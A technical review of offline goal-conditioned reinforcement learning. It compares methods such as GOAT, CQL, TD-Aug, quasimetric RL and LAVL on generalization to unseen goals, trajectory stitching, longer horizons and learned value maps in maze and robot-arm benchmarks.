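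In an invented example, two steps each have an uncertainty weight of 0.8. The first has an advantage of 0.3 and passes the threshold, so its total weight is 0.8 × e^0.6, or 1.46. The second has an advantage of −0.2 and fails, so its total weight is 0.8 × e^−0.4 × 0.05, or 0.027. The first step therefore counts about 54 times as much in training the policy.

Yang and colleagues started from behavioral cloning and added one component at a time, so the measured gain from each component depends partly on the order they chose.

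| Component added | Held-out success | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (behavioral cloning) | 21.7% | |
| Hindsight relabeling (gives GCSL) | 28.8% | 7.1 |
| Advantage weight | 53.1% | 24.3 |
| Selection weight (gives WGCSL) | 62.1% | 9.0 |
| Five value networks instead of one | 63.4% | 1.3 |
| Uncertainty weight (gives GOAT) | 67.9% | 4.5 |
| Expectile regression | 70.9% | 3.0 |

Two thirds of the total gain comes from the advantage and selection weights, which separate good recorded actions from bad ones and don't specifically address unseen goals. A policy that has copied cleaner behavior on the goals the data covers has a cleaner pattern to extend to other goals, which matches how noise affected behavioral cloning in the point task.

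The uncertainty weight is the component meant to help with unfamiliar goals. When Yang and colleagues ranked 10,000 relabeled samples by this weight, the highest weights went to samples that the policy imitated badly and to samples whose goals were far away. Its benefit may therefore come from extra training on distant goals. Consistent with this, an optional weight from the original WGCSL that gives nearby relabeled goals more influence raised success on familiar goals from 88.1% to 88.4% but lowered success on held-out goals from 62.1% to 59.5%.

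The 4.5 points need some caution, because the authors chose the strength of the uncertainty weight separately for each group of tasks and report that the best setting was unstable across tasks. Someone with only recordings, and no simulator to test settings in, might not find the best one.

A change to the value function mattered more than any of GOAT's own additions. GOAT's value networks rate the action that the learned policy would take. Yang and colleagues also tested a variant whose networks rate only the state, which in effect measures how well the noisy recorded behavior would do from there. With this variant, success on familiar goals fell from 90.3% to 87.8%, and success on held-out goals fell from 67.9% to 51.4%. For picking up an object and raising it to a high target, success fell from 71.9% to 17.5%. Both versions use weighted imitation with the same three weights, so the type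 of method doesn't explain the gap.

Generalization also affected how fast an agent learned once it could act again. Yang and colleagues trained agents on the right side of the table, then let them practice with goals on both sides. The agent that started from GOAT's networks learned fastest. Agents that started from CQL improved slowly, and one that started from GCSL did about as well as one that started from an untrained network.

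### Does pessimism block generalization?

Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimism makes it harder to reach unfamiliar goals, but much of the gap between WGCSL and CQL, a pessimistic method, also appears on familiar goals. On average, WGCSL reaches 62.1% of held-out goals and CQL reaches 46.5%, a gap of 15.6 points. On familiar goals the gap is 19.4 points. CQL keeps about 68% of its familiar-goal success on held-out goals, and WGCSL keeps about 70%.

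Most of CQL's deficit on familiar goals comes from three of the nine groups, the sliding and hand tasks, where it succeeds 20%, 44% and 2% of the time, against 70% or more for WGCSL. CQL mostly failed to learn these hard tasks, so its results on them are weak evidence about unfamiliar goals. Without them, CQL averages 92.2% on familiar goals and 64.1% on held-out ones, while WGCSL averages 96.5% and 73.7% (calculated from the paper's full results). CQL's deficit grows from 4 points on familiar goals to almost 10 on held-out ones, so it does seem to generalize worse than WGCSL, though by much less than the averages over all nine groups suggest.

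This cost is concentrated in a few tasks. In Pick Low-High, where every recording keeps the object low, CQL reaches 100% of the low goals but only 44.6% of the high ones, while WGCSL falls from 98.6% to 66.6%. Because the two methods do about equally well on low goals, this is the benchmark's clearest evidence for the claim. But GoFAR, which is weighted imitation, falls from 95.2% to 7.6% on the same tasks. CQL also loses little in Pick Left-Right, where it succeeds 91.9% of the time on the familiar side and 83.5% when both the object and the goal are on the side that the recordings never enter, so pessimism did not confine the arm to the training region there.

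Comparing CQL with WGCSL doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because CQL's policy is trained to choose the highest-rated action while WGCSL's policy is trained to copy recorded ones. Hindsight Q-learning is a fairer comparison because it is exactly CQL with the pessimism penalty set to 0. In the robot benchmark, adding the penalty to hindsight Q-learning raised success on familiar goals from 44.6% to 68.7% and nearly doubled success on held-out goals, from 23.7% to 46.5%.

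For the point task, the table gives the success rate on the near circle, then on the far circle, as the penalty keeps growing.

| Penalty strength | 10 clean trajectories | 10 noisy trajectories | 50 noisy trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hindsight Q-learning) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 16% |
| 0.01 | 21% / 6% | 10% / 2% | 77% / 46% |
| 0.1 | 36% / 6% | 60% / 32% | 95% / 66% |
| 1 (default) | 39% / 1% | 52% / 16% | 84% / 75% |
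| 2 | 45% / 8% | 53% / 19% | 76% / 52% |
| 5 | 34% / 9% | 28% / 7% | 57% / 21% |

With too little pessimism, the agent picks actions whose value it overestimates, and with too much it stays near the data. On fifty noisy trajectories, the best settings come close to WGCSL's 96% and 81%. On ten clean trajectories, no setting exceeds 9% on the far circle, where WGCSL reaches 40%. The claim that pessimism prevents generalization fits this small, narrow dataset much better than it fits the others.

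The other pessimistic method, MSG, trains five value networks and rates an action by their average minus c times their disagreement. As c rises from 1 to 5, success improves on both familiar and held-out goals. From 5 to 7, success on familiar goals still rises, from 68.5% to 69.9%, but success on held-out goals drops from 43.1% to 39.4%. This is the most direct evidence in the robot tasks of a trade-off between caution and generalization, but the drop is less than 4 points and appears only at c = 7.

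GOAT, the best method in the benchmark, is mildly pessimistic. Its expectile regression penalizes an overestimate up to nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate. Adding expectile regression to WGCSL raised held-out success from 62.1% to 65.1%, whereas adding CQL's penalty did not help. Whether pessimism helps seems to depend on which values a method lowers, and by how much. Yang and colleagues describe GOAT as optimistic about goals and pessimistic about actions.

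All of these numbers come from tasks in which optimism about unfamiliar goals is usually right. None of the groups puts a barrier between the covered region and the held-out one, and lifting an object higher or pushing it to the left takes much the same skill as the recorded movements. A method that heads confidently for a goal behind a wall would score no worse here, so the ranking can't be used to choose a method for a setting where some unfamiliar goals are out of reach.

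### Later tests of the ranking

Few independent studies have retested the ranking. *GOPlan* (2023) reused four of the nine groups, with pushing and picking tasks, but compared average return (the reward collected over an episode) instead of success rate. Its method learns models that predict the next state and uses them to simulate the outcomes of candidate actions. The version that also plans at test time beat WGCSL by nearly 20% on average, and its results varied less between familiar and held-out tasks than GOAT's.

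Planning plausibly has an advantage here because the effect of a push doesn't depend on the goal. The model's training data can therefore cover a goal that the policy was never trained on. The advantage should shrink when the goal lies in a region where the model has no data either, as on the left side of the table.

*GOPlan* also tested Actionable Models on ten standard datasets without held-out regions. Actionable Models had an average return of 31.6, against 36.1 for WGCSL, and more than half of that gap came from the hand task. In Yang and colleagues' results, the pessimistic method was also behind on familiar goals.

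Some recent work doesn't hold out a region of goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) defines its task as reaching any goal that occurs in the dataset. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses a held-out suite of 700 test episodes, but most of the goals come from a validation split of recorded states. Those exact states are new to the agent, but the training data may thoroughly cover the region around them. Success on such a suite measures interpolation, as does success on the random split of cells in Schaul and colleagues' gridworld.

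Later papers that discuss goals outside the training data still report problems with them. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025), which uses one network to generate the weights of a separate policy for each goal, lists erratic policies for out-of-distribution goals as a key failure mode. An unfamiliar goal can distort the whole policy in this design, whereas an ordinary network would only receive an unusual input.

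The strongest recent result on held-out regions comes from imitation learning. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on five simulated manipulation tasks with goals outside the demonstrations. It succeeded 79% of the time, 2.63 times the rate of a matched goal-conditioned imitation policy (about 30%). The best competing method designed for extrapolation reached about 58%. On two real-robot tasks, their policy beat ordinary imitation by an average of 32 percentage points.

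The method treats an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one plus a difference. Suppose the demonstrations cover targets 10 to 20 centimeters away and the user asks for 25. The policy can look up a demonstration at 15 centimeters and add a difference of 10. Some pairs of demonstrations differ by that much, so both parts appear in the training data. The network predicts the action from a restricted kind of interaction between the demonstration and the difference, which keeps it from learning an arbitrary rule that would fail outside the data.

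Jung and colleagues prove that the error on unseen goals is at most a constant times the training error. The proof assumes that the expert's behavior has this simple structure and that the required differences occur in training. Like Yang and colleagues, they assume that the expert's rule is the same in both regions, so a wall across the held-out region would make this method fail too. Their theory gives users two checks to make before sending the robot anywhere. The first compares trained policies by their error on held-out data. The second tests whether the difference that a particular goal requires is among those covered in training, so it gives an answer for each goal, unlike an average success rate.

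## Experiments with new start and goal pairs and longer distances

An agent can fail to reach a goal it saw in training because it has never pursued that goal from its current position or from so far away. In the experiments below, the agent has usually seen both the start and the goal in training but not that combination, whereas the previous section tested new goals in held-out regions.

### Two trajectories that cross

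Suppose five cells form a plus sign, with cell 3 at the center, cell 1 to its left, cell 4 to its right, cell 2 below it and cell 5 above it. The agent can step right or up. Half of the recorded trajectories run from cell 1 through 3 to 4, and the other half run from cell 2 through 3 to 5. At test time, the agent starts in cell 2 and must reach cell 4, which takes one step up and one step right. The recordings contain both steps, but no single trajectory goes from cell 2 to cell 4.

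Raj Ghugare and colleagues use this example in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) to explain why imitation has no guarantee of stitching. Hindsight relabeling turns the two trajectories into six rows:

| State | Action | Goals paired with this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | right | 4 |
| 2 | up | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | up | 5 |

No row pairs cell 2 with goal 4, and more recordings of the same two trips would only repeat these six rows. So the imitation learner has to guess what to do in cell 2 when the goal is cell 4.

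Ghugare and colleagues measure this gap by comparing the recordings with a mixed policy. In each cell, this policy chooses actions in proportion to how often they were recorded there, so in cell 3 it goes right half the time wherever it came from. They prove that the mixed policy visits each state as often as it appears in the recordings, but it also makes trips that no recording contains, such as from cell 2 to cell 4. They define combinatorial generalization as the difference between a learner's success on the mixed policy's start-goal pairs and its success on the recorded pairs.

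Value learning can fill in the missing pair. With γ = 0.9, cell 3 has a value of 0.9 for goal 4, which is one step away. The step up from cell 2 leads to cell 3, so that step has a value of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, for goal 4. This is temporal-difference (TD) learning, the bootstrapping from the corridor example, and it works without a trajectory that makes the whole trip. It does require a training row that pairs cell 2 with goal 4. Relabeling within a trajectory never produces that row, but drawing some goals at random from the whole dataset does. In the corridor, random goals gave cell 9 a value of 0 because no recorded step led there. Here the recorded steps lead to the goal, so the same procedure gives the right value.

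Monte Carlo learning trains a value on what happened later in the recording, without bootstrapping. If the learner pairs cell 2 with goal 4, it records a failure because the trajectory ended in cell 5. In a table with one entry per pair, the trip therefore gets a value of 0. A network might do better by generalizing from similar pairs, and several experiments below test whether it does.

### Why imitation sometimes seems to stitch

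Imitation learners had scored well on the mazes in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The mazes were supposed to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that in most test pairs, the start and goal already occurred together in a training trajectory. The direction of travel also depended largely on location. In the top row of the U-shaped maze, for instance, the recorded agent always moved right, so a policy could choose well there without using the goal.

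The new data covered the same mazes, with a rolling ball and with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, the regions overlapped only slightly, and the starts and goals within a region were random. Two imitation learners, RvS (a plain network) and the Decision Transformer (a sequence model that also takes in the recent history), performed poorly when the start and goal were in different regions. Neither training the transformer on 10 million recorded steps, ten times the original amount, nor adding layers helped much.

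The learners' occasional successes seem to come from shortcuts that happened to work. In a five-state example much like the plus sign, the researchers trained ten transformers that differed only in their random seed. Three solved the stitching task because they had learned to step up from the starting state whatever the goal was. The other seven failed because they had learned to step right for the task's goal whatever the state was. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. When the researchers changed the recordings so that the best action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten transformers failed.

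A policy that ignores its goal but happens to be right can have the same success rate as one that joins trajectories. Changing the goal while keeping the state fixed can distinguish the two. The researchers ran this check on their small examples, and it would take little compute to run on larger benchmarks.

Their remedy, temporal data augmentation, adds the missing rows directly:

1. Group all recorded states into clusters of nearby states before training.
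2. Take an ordinary relabeled row, such as "in cell 2, with goal 3, go up."
3. Half of the time, pick another state from the goal's cluster. Here it could be cell 3 as it appears in the trajectory from 1 to 4.
4. Replace the goal with a later state from that other trajectory, which gives "in cell 2, with goal 4, go up."

With this change, both learners improved on five of the six maze tasks, and success rose by up to a factor of 2.5 across the experiments. The method also helped on most tasks with camera images, even though the clusters were based on simple pixel-by-pixel distance.

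The clusters are also the method's weak point. The supporting proof assumes that states close together are about equally easy to reach, which isn't true of states on opposite sides of a thin wall. If one cluster includes cells on both sides, the method can take a trajectory that ends on the near side and assign it a goal on the far side. The policy then learns to walk up to the wall when its goal is on the other side. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that a good local distance can be hard to obtain.

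### OGBench's mazes of short trajectories

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) argue in *OGBench* that stitching is needed even when every recorded trajectory is optimal, because no dataset contains an expert trajectory between every pair of places. In their stitching datasets for mazes, each trajectory covers at most four cells, and the longest tests require joining up to eight trajectories. The medium and large mazes copy D4RL's layouts, and the giant maze is twice the size of the large one. A "teleport" maze contains black holes that send the agent to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. Each task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, and the score is the average success rate.

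In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) changed how the network encodes goals but kept the same imitation rows. Their method, BYOL-γ, trains an encoder to predict the encoding of a state some random number of steps later in the same trajectory. The policy receives both its state and its goal through this encoder. If cell 4 gets nearly the same encoding as cell 3, which comes just before it, a policy in cell 2 will respond to goal 4 as it does to goal 3, by stepping up.

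The method uses neither bootstrapping nor negative examples, which are pairs of states that training pushes apart. Lawson and colleagues argue that contrastive learning, a common alternative, underestimates the potential for stitching because it uses states from different trajectories only as negatives.

The table gives success rates on the stitching datasets. "TD encoding" is a related method that learns its encoding with bootstrapping.

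| Task | Plain cloning | BYOL-γ | TD encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 45% | 58% | 64% |
| Ant, large maze | 3% | 19% | 23% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29% | 51% | 42% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6% | 13% | 11% |
| Ant with camera images, medium maze | 67% | 68% | 49% |
| Ant with camera images, large maze | 24% | 26% | 29% |

Averaged over these tasks and two others, BYOL-γ reached 35%, against 26% for plain cloning and 32% for the TD encoding. Its gains came mostly in the tasks without camera images. As with GOAT's uncertainty weight, the researchers picked the best strength of the encoding loss for each task, which may inflate the results.

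To measure the effect of distance, they placed intermediate goals along the shortest route to each test goal. Success fell for every method once the goal was more than four cells away, the length of the training trajectories. BYOL-γ's success fell most slowly, but in the giant maze no method ever reached the distant goals.

TD-Aug, a 2026 method from Lawson and colleagues, also adds training rows, but it samples their goals from a learned model instead of using clusters. This geometric horizon model takes a state and an action and outputs a possible future state. Its training target is the next recorded state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state that the model itself predicts from a later point in the trajectory. Because the model is trained partly on its own samples, it can output states from other trajectories. Half of the policy's training goals come from the model, and the other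 half are ordinary relabeled goals.

The paper bootstraps from the next recorded action, which simplifies training but limits stitching. In the plus sign, the recorded action after arriving in cell 3 from cell 2 is always up, and every step up from cell 3 ends in cell 5. An exact version of this model would therefore never propose cell 4 from cell 2. It can join two trajectories only if they share a whole step, not just a cell. Shared steps should be common in the mazes, where many noisy trajectories pass through every corridor.

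The next table gives success rates for the point maze, where the agent is a moving dot. "Step-by-step model" also generates new goals but predicts one step at a time. Quasimetric RL learns a distance that always obeys the triangle inequality.

| Maze | Plain cloning | Step-by-step model | TD-Aug | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| Large | 26% | 51% | 97% | 89% |
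| Giant | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Teleport | 44% | 40% | 66% | 2% |

TD-Aug raised average success from 31% to 79%, compared with 50% for Ghugare and colleagues' clustering method. Success was only 37% when the extra goals came from a model trained without bootstrapping, so most of TD-Aug's gain comes from joining trajectories. The researchers re-collected the point-maze data because the original agents often sat idle after arriving, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable with older ones.

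With an ant that receives only camera images, TD-Aug raised success from 45% to 84% in the medium maze but only from 12% to 28% in the large one. Contrastive learning of values did about as well. HIQL, in which one policy sets subgoals for another, did better, averaging 69% over the two mazes against 56% for TD-Aug. TD-Aug also helped a robot arm whose recordings each contained a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button. Success on tasks that chain several actions rose from 13% to 52%, but was only 31% with three cubes.

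The best imitation methods now handle medium mazes well, and large ones too when the agent is a dot. They still struggle in giant mazes, and in large mazes when the agent has a complicated body or must work from camera images. Much of the remaining difficulty may lie in choosing where to go next, since Opryshko and colleagues' policy reached most of its goals in a giant maze once it was given nearby subgoals.

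### Temporal-difference learning against Monte Carlo learning

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared the two kinds of value learning in an online setting. Their agent collected 500 million steps of its own experience on a small grid, where it picked up boxes and put them on target cells. The researchers controlled which tasks it practiced so that they could test the two cases distinguished earlier separately. They call these exact stitching, where the practiced trips share a waypoint, and generalized stitching, where they don't. A third case, no stitching, used new trips of the same kind as the practiced ones, mainly to check that the algorithms worked.

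Their test of exact stitching splits a 6×6 board into quarters. During training, all the boxes start in one quarter and the agent moves them to a neighboring quarter, but in the test it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a standard TD method, the deep Q-network (DQN), was nearly perfect on the test, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. With more boxes, only the DQN still had meaningful success, and with four boxes it fell to 0% too.

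The number of possible arrangements helps explain the collapse. An efficient practice trip keeps every box within two neighboring quarters of the board. With one box, every arrangement meets this condition. By direct count, the share falls to 74% with two boxes, 41% with three and 20% with four. An agent that drops a box too early, the mistake described in the first section, can produce an arrangement that doesn't meet it. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw more of these unfamiliar arrangements among the failures as the number of boxes grew.

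For generalized stitching, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. With three boxes, for example, the agent trains on moving two and must then move all three. The Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well as the TD methods on this test. Contrastive RL, which learns to distinguish the states that followed an action from random ones, still did well with four boxes after training to move only three. In a direct comparison of TD and Monte Carlo versions, the TD version of the DQN performed almost as well in the test as in training, and the other methods did only slightly worse in the test, except for the Monte Carlo DQN, which performed poorly overall, probably because it explored badly.

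Generalized stitching turned out to be easier than exact stitching, though it ought to be harder because the practiced pieces don't meet. Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out that all the states on the way are familiar in the box-placing test, because the targets belong to the goal and don't appear in the state, but are often unfamiliar in the quarters test. The tests therefore differ in both the type of stitching and the familiarity of the path, and we can't tell from the results which matters more. A test of exact stitching with a fully familiar path would separate the two.

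The size of the value network mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. Replacing a network of two 256-unit layers with one of eight 1,024-unit layers narrowed the gap between practice and test for both methods. Ghugare and colleagues gained almost nothing from a larger transformer, but they trained an imitation policy on fixed recordings that never contained the test pairs, whereas the box-moving agent learned values and kept collecting experience. A larger network may make better use of connections between trajectories when its training method already rewards them, which imitation does not. None of these studies varies both network size and training method on the same data.

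### From near goals to far ones

Many trips in the larger mazes are also longer than any training trajectory, so they require the horizon generalization that Myers and colleagues define, in which being optimal on short trips makes a policy optimal on all trips. Their argument for it rests on planning invariance, which concerns a single decision. If a planner proposes a waypoint w on the way from state s to goal g, the policy is planning invariant when

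π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

so that it acts the same whether the user names the goal or the waypoint. Such a policy gains nothing from a planner.

Suppose a policy is planning invariant and optimal for every trip shorter than 10 steps, and its goal is 16 steps away. A shortest route has a waypoint 8 steps along, and the policy takes the same action for the goal as for that waypoint. The policy is optimal for the waypoint, so this action is a correct first step toward the goal. The goal is then 15 steps away, and the same argument applies again. The policy is therefore optimal for every trip shorter than 20 steps. Repeating the reasoning extends the limit to 40 steps, then 80, and it reaches 1,280 after seven doublings from the original 10.

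Myers and colleagues use quasimetrics to prove that policies with both properties exist. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ by direction, for example when a door opens only one way. They define theirs by dividing the discounted chance of being at the goal when starting there by the chance when starting from s, then taking the logarithm. In a deterministic maze, this distance is the number of steps to the goal times a constant, about 0.105 for γ = 0.9. A policy that always picks the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal is planning invariant for a planner that uses the same distances.

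The proof assumes these distances are the true ones, and a policy that follows true distances is already optimal everywhere. The paper calls horizon generalization trivial from one perspective. The theorem shows that it is possible. The authors also construct policies that are optimal up to some distance and fail one step beyond it, so optimal behavior over short distances does not guarantee horizon generalization.

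#### How much success survives each doubling

In practice, a policy's success rate falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measure this with η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance doubles. They define a policy's "reach" as the sum of its success rates over all distances, and show that it is infinite whenever η is at least 0.5, because each doubling adds twice as many new distances as the one before, which makes up for success rates that fall by half.

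A policy with infinite reach can still have a very low success rate at a particular distance. If a policy always succeeds within 10 steps, its success rate at 1,280 steps is 21% with η = 0.8 and less than 1% with η = 0.5, though its reach is infinite in both cases.

In a small navigation task, the researchers compared several ways of building the value network. Networks that used the straight-line distance between learned encodings had an η of about 0.5, and a quasimetric network had about 0.8. Policies with higher η gained less from a planner, as the theory predicts. The researchers also tried storing distances in a table instead of a network and repeatedly replacing each distance with the shortest sum through any waypoint. This method, which is close to a textbook shortest-path algorithm, produced almost perfect horizon generalization.

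They then trained an ant on goals at most 10 meters away and tested it on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the network design affected how quickly success declined, and no method generalized perfectly. The quasimetric network also kept more of its success than a standard network in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid robot.

Later results for quasimetrics are mixed. In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' box-moving task, a quasimetric network learned more slowly than ordinary contrastive RL and had a wider gap between training and test performance. They suggest that letting distance depend on direction adds needless complexity when every trip takes as long as its reverse. That explanation is doubtful, because travel in the point mazes is also roughly symmetric, and quasimetric RL tied for the best result in the giant one. The same method averaged only 1% success in the ant mazes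 with camera images, so its good results in simple mazes didn't carry over to image inputs.

#### Where the argument breaks

The argument requires a policy to succeed on every short trip, because a policy can be planning invariant and still perform badly. A random policy is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it does poorly on short trips and worse on long ones. A policy can fail in the same way in part of a maze if no recording passes through a doorway. The short trip through that doorway is then untested, and so is every longer trip that depends on it. A later section compares planners and policies on data with no door crossings.

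A learned distance can be correct for every short trip and wrong for a long one. For example, a corridor of 31 cells, numbered 0 to 30, could bend back so that cells 0 and 30 lie on either side of a thin wall. The true distance between them is 30 steps, but a network might estimate 3 because the cells are close in space. If all its estimates equal the shortest distances around a closed loop of 33 steps, they obey the triangle inequality and are correct for every pair up to 16 steps apart. An agent in cell 0 with cell 30 as its goal would then stay where it is, because the estimated distance to the goal is 3 steps from cell 0 and 4 from cell 1.

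A planner that uses the same distances wouldn't help this agent, because it would find no waypoint between the two cells and would propose the goal itself. The triangle inequality only limits how long a distance can be, so it doesn't rule out false shortcuts. The tabular method avoids them because it starts from the lengths of recorded trips, which are never shorter than the best route. Maps of learned values in the next section show errors that grow with the size of the maze.

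Random outcomes cause a separate problem. Myers and colleagues extend their proofs to random environments, but methods that learn distances often assume that an action always has the same outcome in a given state. Park and colleagues warn that such methods become too optimistic when outcomes are random, because a lucky trip looks like a short route. The teleport maze tests this with a black hole that sometimes drops the agent near its goal and sometimes in the dead end. Quasimetric RL reached 89% in the ordinary large maze but 2% in the teleport maze, where plain cloning reached 44%.

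## Maps of learned value estimates

A map of an agent's value function can help explain why the agent failed to reach a goal, which a success rate alone doesn't show. To make the map, researchers fix a goal g, compute V(s, g) for every state s in a maze, and color each position by its value. They then compare the map with the true number of steps to the goal, which a shortest-path search gives exactly in a small grid.

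Suppose a maze has three rows and five columns. The top and bottom rows are open corridors, and a wall fills the middle row except for a gap in column 5. The goal is the bottom-left cell. From the top-left cell, the agent has to walk right, go down through the gap and walk back, which takes ten steps. A network that ignores the wall would estimate two. With γ = 0.9, the top row has these values:

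| Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True steps to the goal | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| True value | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Value if the network ignores the wall | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The two sets of values are identical in the gap and in the bottom row. An agent that always moves to the best-rated neighboring cell therefore succeeds from any of those cells with either set, and a test that starts only there gives a 100% success rate for both. In columns 2 to 4 of the top row, the wrong values rise to the left, so the agent walks to column 1 and gets stuck above the wall. An imitation policy might still turn right there because the recorded agents did, and then the success rate would show no sign of the error.

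### Value that leaks through walls

Hyungkyu Kang, Byeongchan Kim and Min-hwan Oh drew maps like this for a simulated ant in a large maze, using recordings that each cover only a short stretch of it. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, they compare two methods:

- Goal-conditioned implicit value learning (GCIVL) trains a plain network by bootstrapping and gives more weight to the better recorded outcomes.
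- Quasimetric RL (QRL) trains a quasimetric network, whose distances always obey the triangle inequality and may depend on direction. Its objective pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible while holding the distance across each recorded step to at most one.

GCIVL's map showed overgeneralization, with high values just across a wall from the goal. In QRL's map, values decreased along the corridors.

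Because the methods differ in both network and objective, the researchers also tested the two remaining combinations.

| | GCIVL's objective | QRL's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Value leaks through the walls | Training becomes unstable and fails |
| Quasimetric network | Much less leakage | Values follow the corridors |

With GCIVL's objective, changing only the network removes most of the leak, so the original network caused most of it. QRL's objective probably fails with a plain network because such a network doesn't tie long distances to short ones. The objective can push distant pairs apart indefinitely while still respecting its limit on single steps.

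Besides GCIVL, the leak appeared in two other value-learning methods with plain networks, and in contrastive RL when it scored a state and a goal by multiplying their encodings together. Contrastive RL leaked little when it used the distance between the encodings instead, but small ripples covered its map.

The three-row maze shows the quasimetric network's advantage most clearly. Suppose a network has correctly learned that the bottom cell in column 3 is eight steps from the top-left cell and two steps from the goal cell. A plain network could still estimate that the goal is two steps from the top-left cell. A quasimetric network can't, because the triangle inequality requires that distance to be at least 8 − 2 = 6 steps. One correct long distance therefore limits the errors in related distances. False shortcuts remain possible, as in the looped corridor of the previous section, but only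 if many distances are wrong together.

Kang, Kim and Oh judged the maps by eye, without computing true step counts. They also measured Kendall order consistency, the fraction of state pairs on an optimal trajectory to the goal in which the later state has the higher value. True values score 1, and random ones score about 0.5. In the three-row maze, the values that ignore the wall get 35 of the 55 pairs on the ten-step route right, a score of 0.64.

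In their tests, plain networks ordered values less accurately as the discount factor approached 1, and some scores fell close to 0.5. This is a serious limitation because trips through the giant mazes can take thousands of steps, and the researchers say the discount factor must be above 0.995 to carry the reward that far. They also say that a high score is necessary for good performance but not sufficient, since the score covers values along only one route.

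### Better maps without better success

A clean map doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach its goals. On the recordings behind these maps, Kang, Kim and Oh report that GCIVL and QRL both succeed 18% of the time. HIQL, the subgoal-setting method from the previous section, reaches 67% with a plain value network and much the same objective as GCIVL. When a dot replaces the ant in the same maze, GCIVL succeeds 12% of the time and QRL 84%. The dot only needs the right direction, while the ant also has to coordinate its legs, so a good map may help the ant less.

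QRL also performs poorly outside mazes. The next table gives success rates for a simulated robot arm that moves cubes or operates drawers, a window and locks.

| Task | GCIVL | QRL |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 53% | 5% |
| Two cubes | 36% | 1% |
| Three cubes | 1% | 0% |
| Scene | 42% | 5% |

GCIVL with a quasimetric network did not collapse on these tasks, so the researchers attribute QRL's near-zero results to its objective. But the quasimetric network also tended to lower GCIVL's success on these tasks, and in the mazes GCIVL with this network still did worse than QRL. The objective therefore affects success even where it has little visible effect on the leak.

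Earlier quasimetric methods have trouble with random outcomes, as seen in the teleport maze. They also fail when the recorded behavior is poor, according to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

*Mollified Value Learning* (Viswanath, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between value maps and success rates. It mapped GCIVL's values for a dot in a large maze and found that the contours did not point toward the goal. The paper then added a penalty that samples random points around each state and discourages the value from rising faster than the straight-line distance to them. The contours then lined up with the goal, but success went from 52% to 48%, a difference within the noise.

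The penalty did help a version of GCIVL that used the goal encoding from *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025), which describes a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. That version's map had severe jitter, and the penalty raised its success rate from 46% to 77%. However, the penalty could encourage a leak through a thin wall, because its sampled points can fall on the far side, and a correct map changes value abruptly across the wall.

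### A distance between learned encodings

Kang, Kim and Oh propose a network with less built-in structure than a quasimetric. Their Latent Alignment Network (LAN) has one encoder for states and another for goals, and its value is minus the straight-line distance between the two outputs:

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖

The network can place two cells far apart in the encoding even if they are neighbors across a wall. The maps suggest that several kinds of learned distance, including some that aren't quasimetric, reduce the leak of value across walls.

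The full method, LAVL, combines this network with HIQL's two-level policy. It also penalizes value changes between consecutive recorded states that are much larger than one step's worth. The table averages success over three bodies (a dot, an ant and a humanoid) and two kinds of recording.

| Method | Medium mazes | Large mazes | Giant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVL | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| HIQL | 87% | 51% | 21% |
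| QRL | 58% | 45% | 22% |
| GCIVL | 48% | 16% | 0% |

The gap between LAVL and GCIVL reflects both the network and the policy that sets subgoals. An ablation separates them, using recordings of long trips for the ant and of varied object handling for the arm:

| Task | GCIVL | GCIVL with LAN | HIQL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 72% | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| Ant, large maze | 16% | 52% | 91% | 92% |
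| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 1% | 65% | 83% |
| One cube | 53% | 68% | 15% | 79% |
| Scene | 42% | 64% | 38% | 87% |

In the giant maze, the new network almost never succeeds without subgoals. With subgoals, it helps most when the recordings are short and the agent has to stitch them together. On short recordings of the ant in the giant maze, HIQL succeeds 2% of the time, while LAVL succeeds 68% of the time without the continuity penalty and 78% with it. The penalty helps far more for the dot, raising success from 28% to 91%.

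LAN's advantage over other distance-based networks also varies by task. When Kang, Kim and Oh replaced LAN with alternatives in LAVL, a quasimetric network and a network with one shared encoder roughly matched it for the ant in the giant maze. In the scene task, LAN reached 88%, while the alternatives stayed below 20%.

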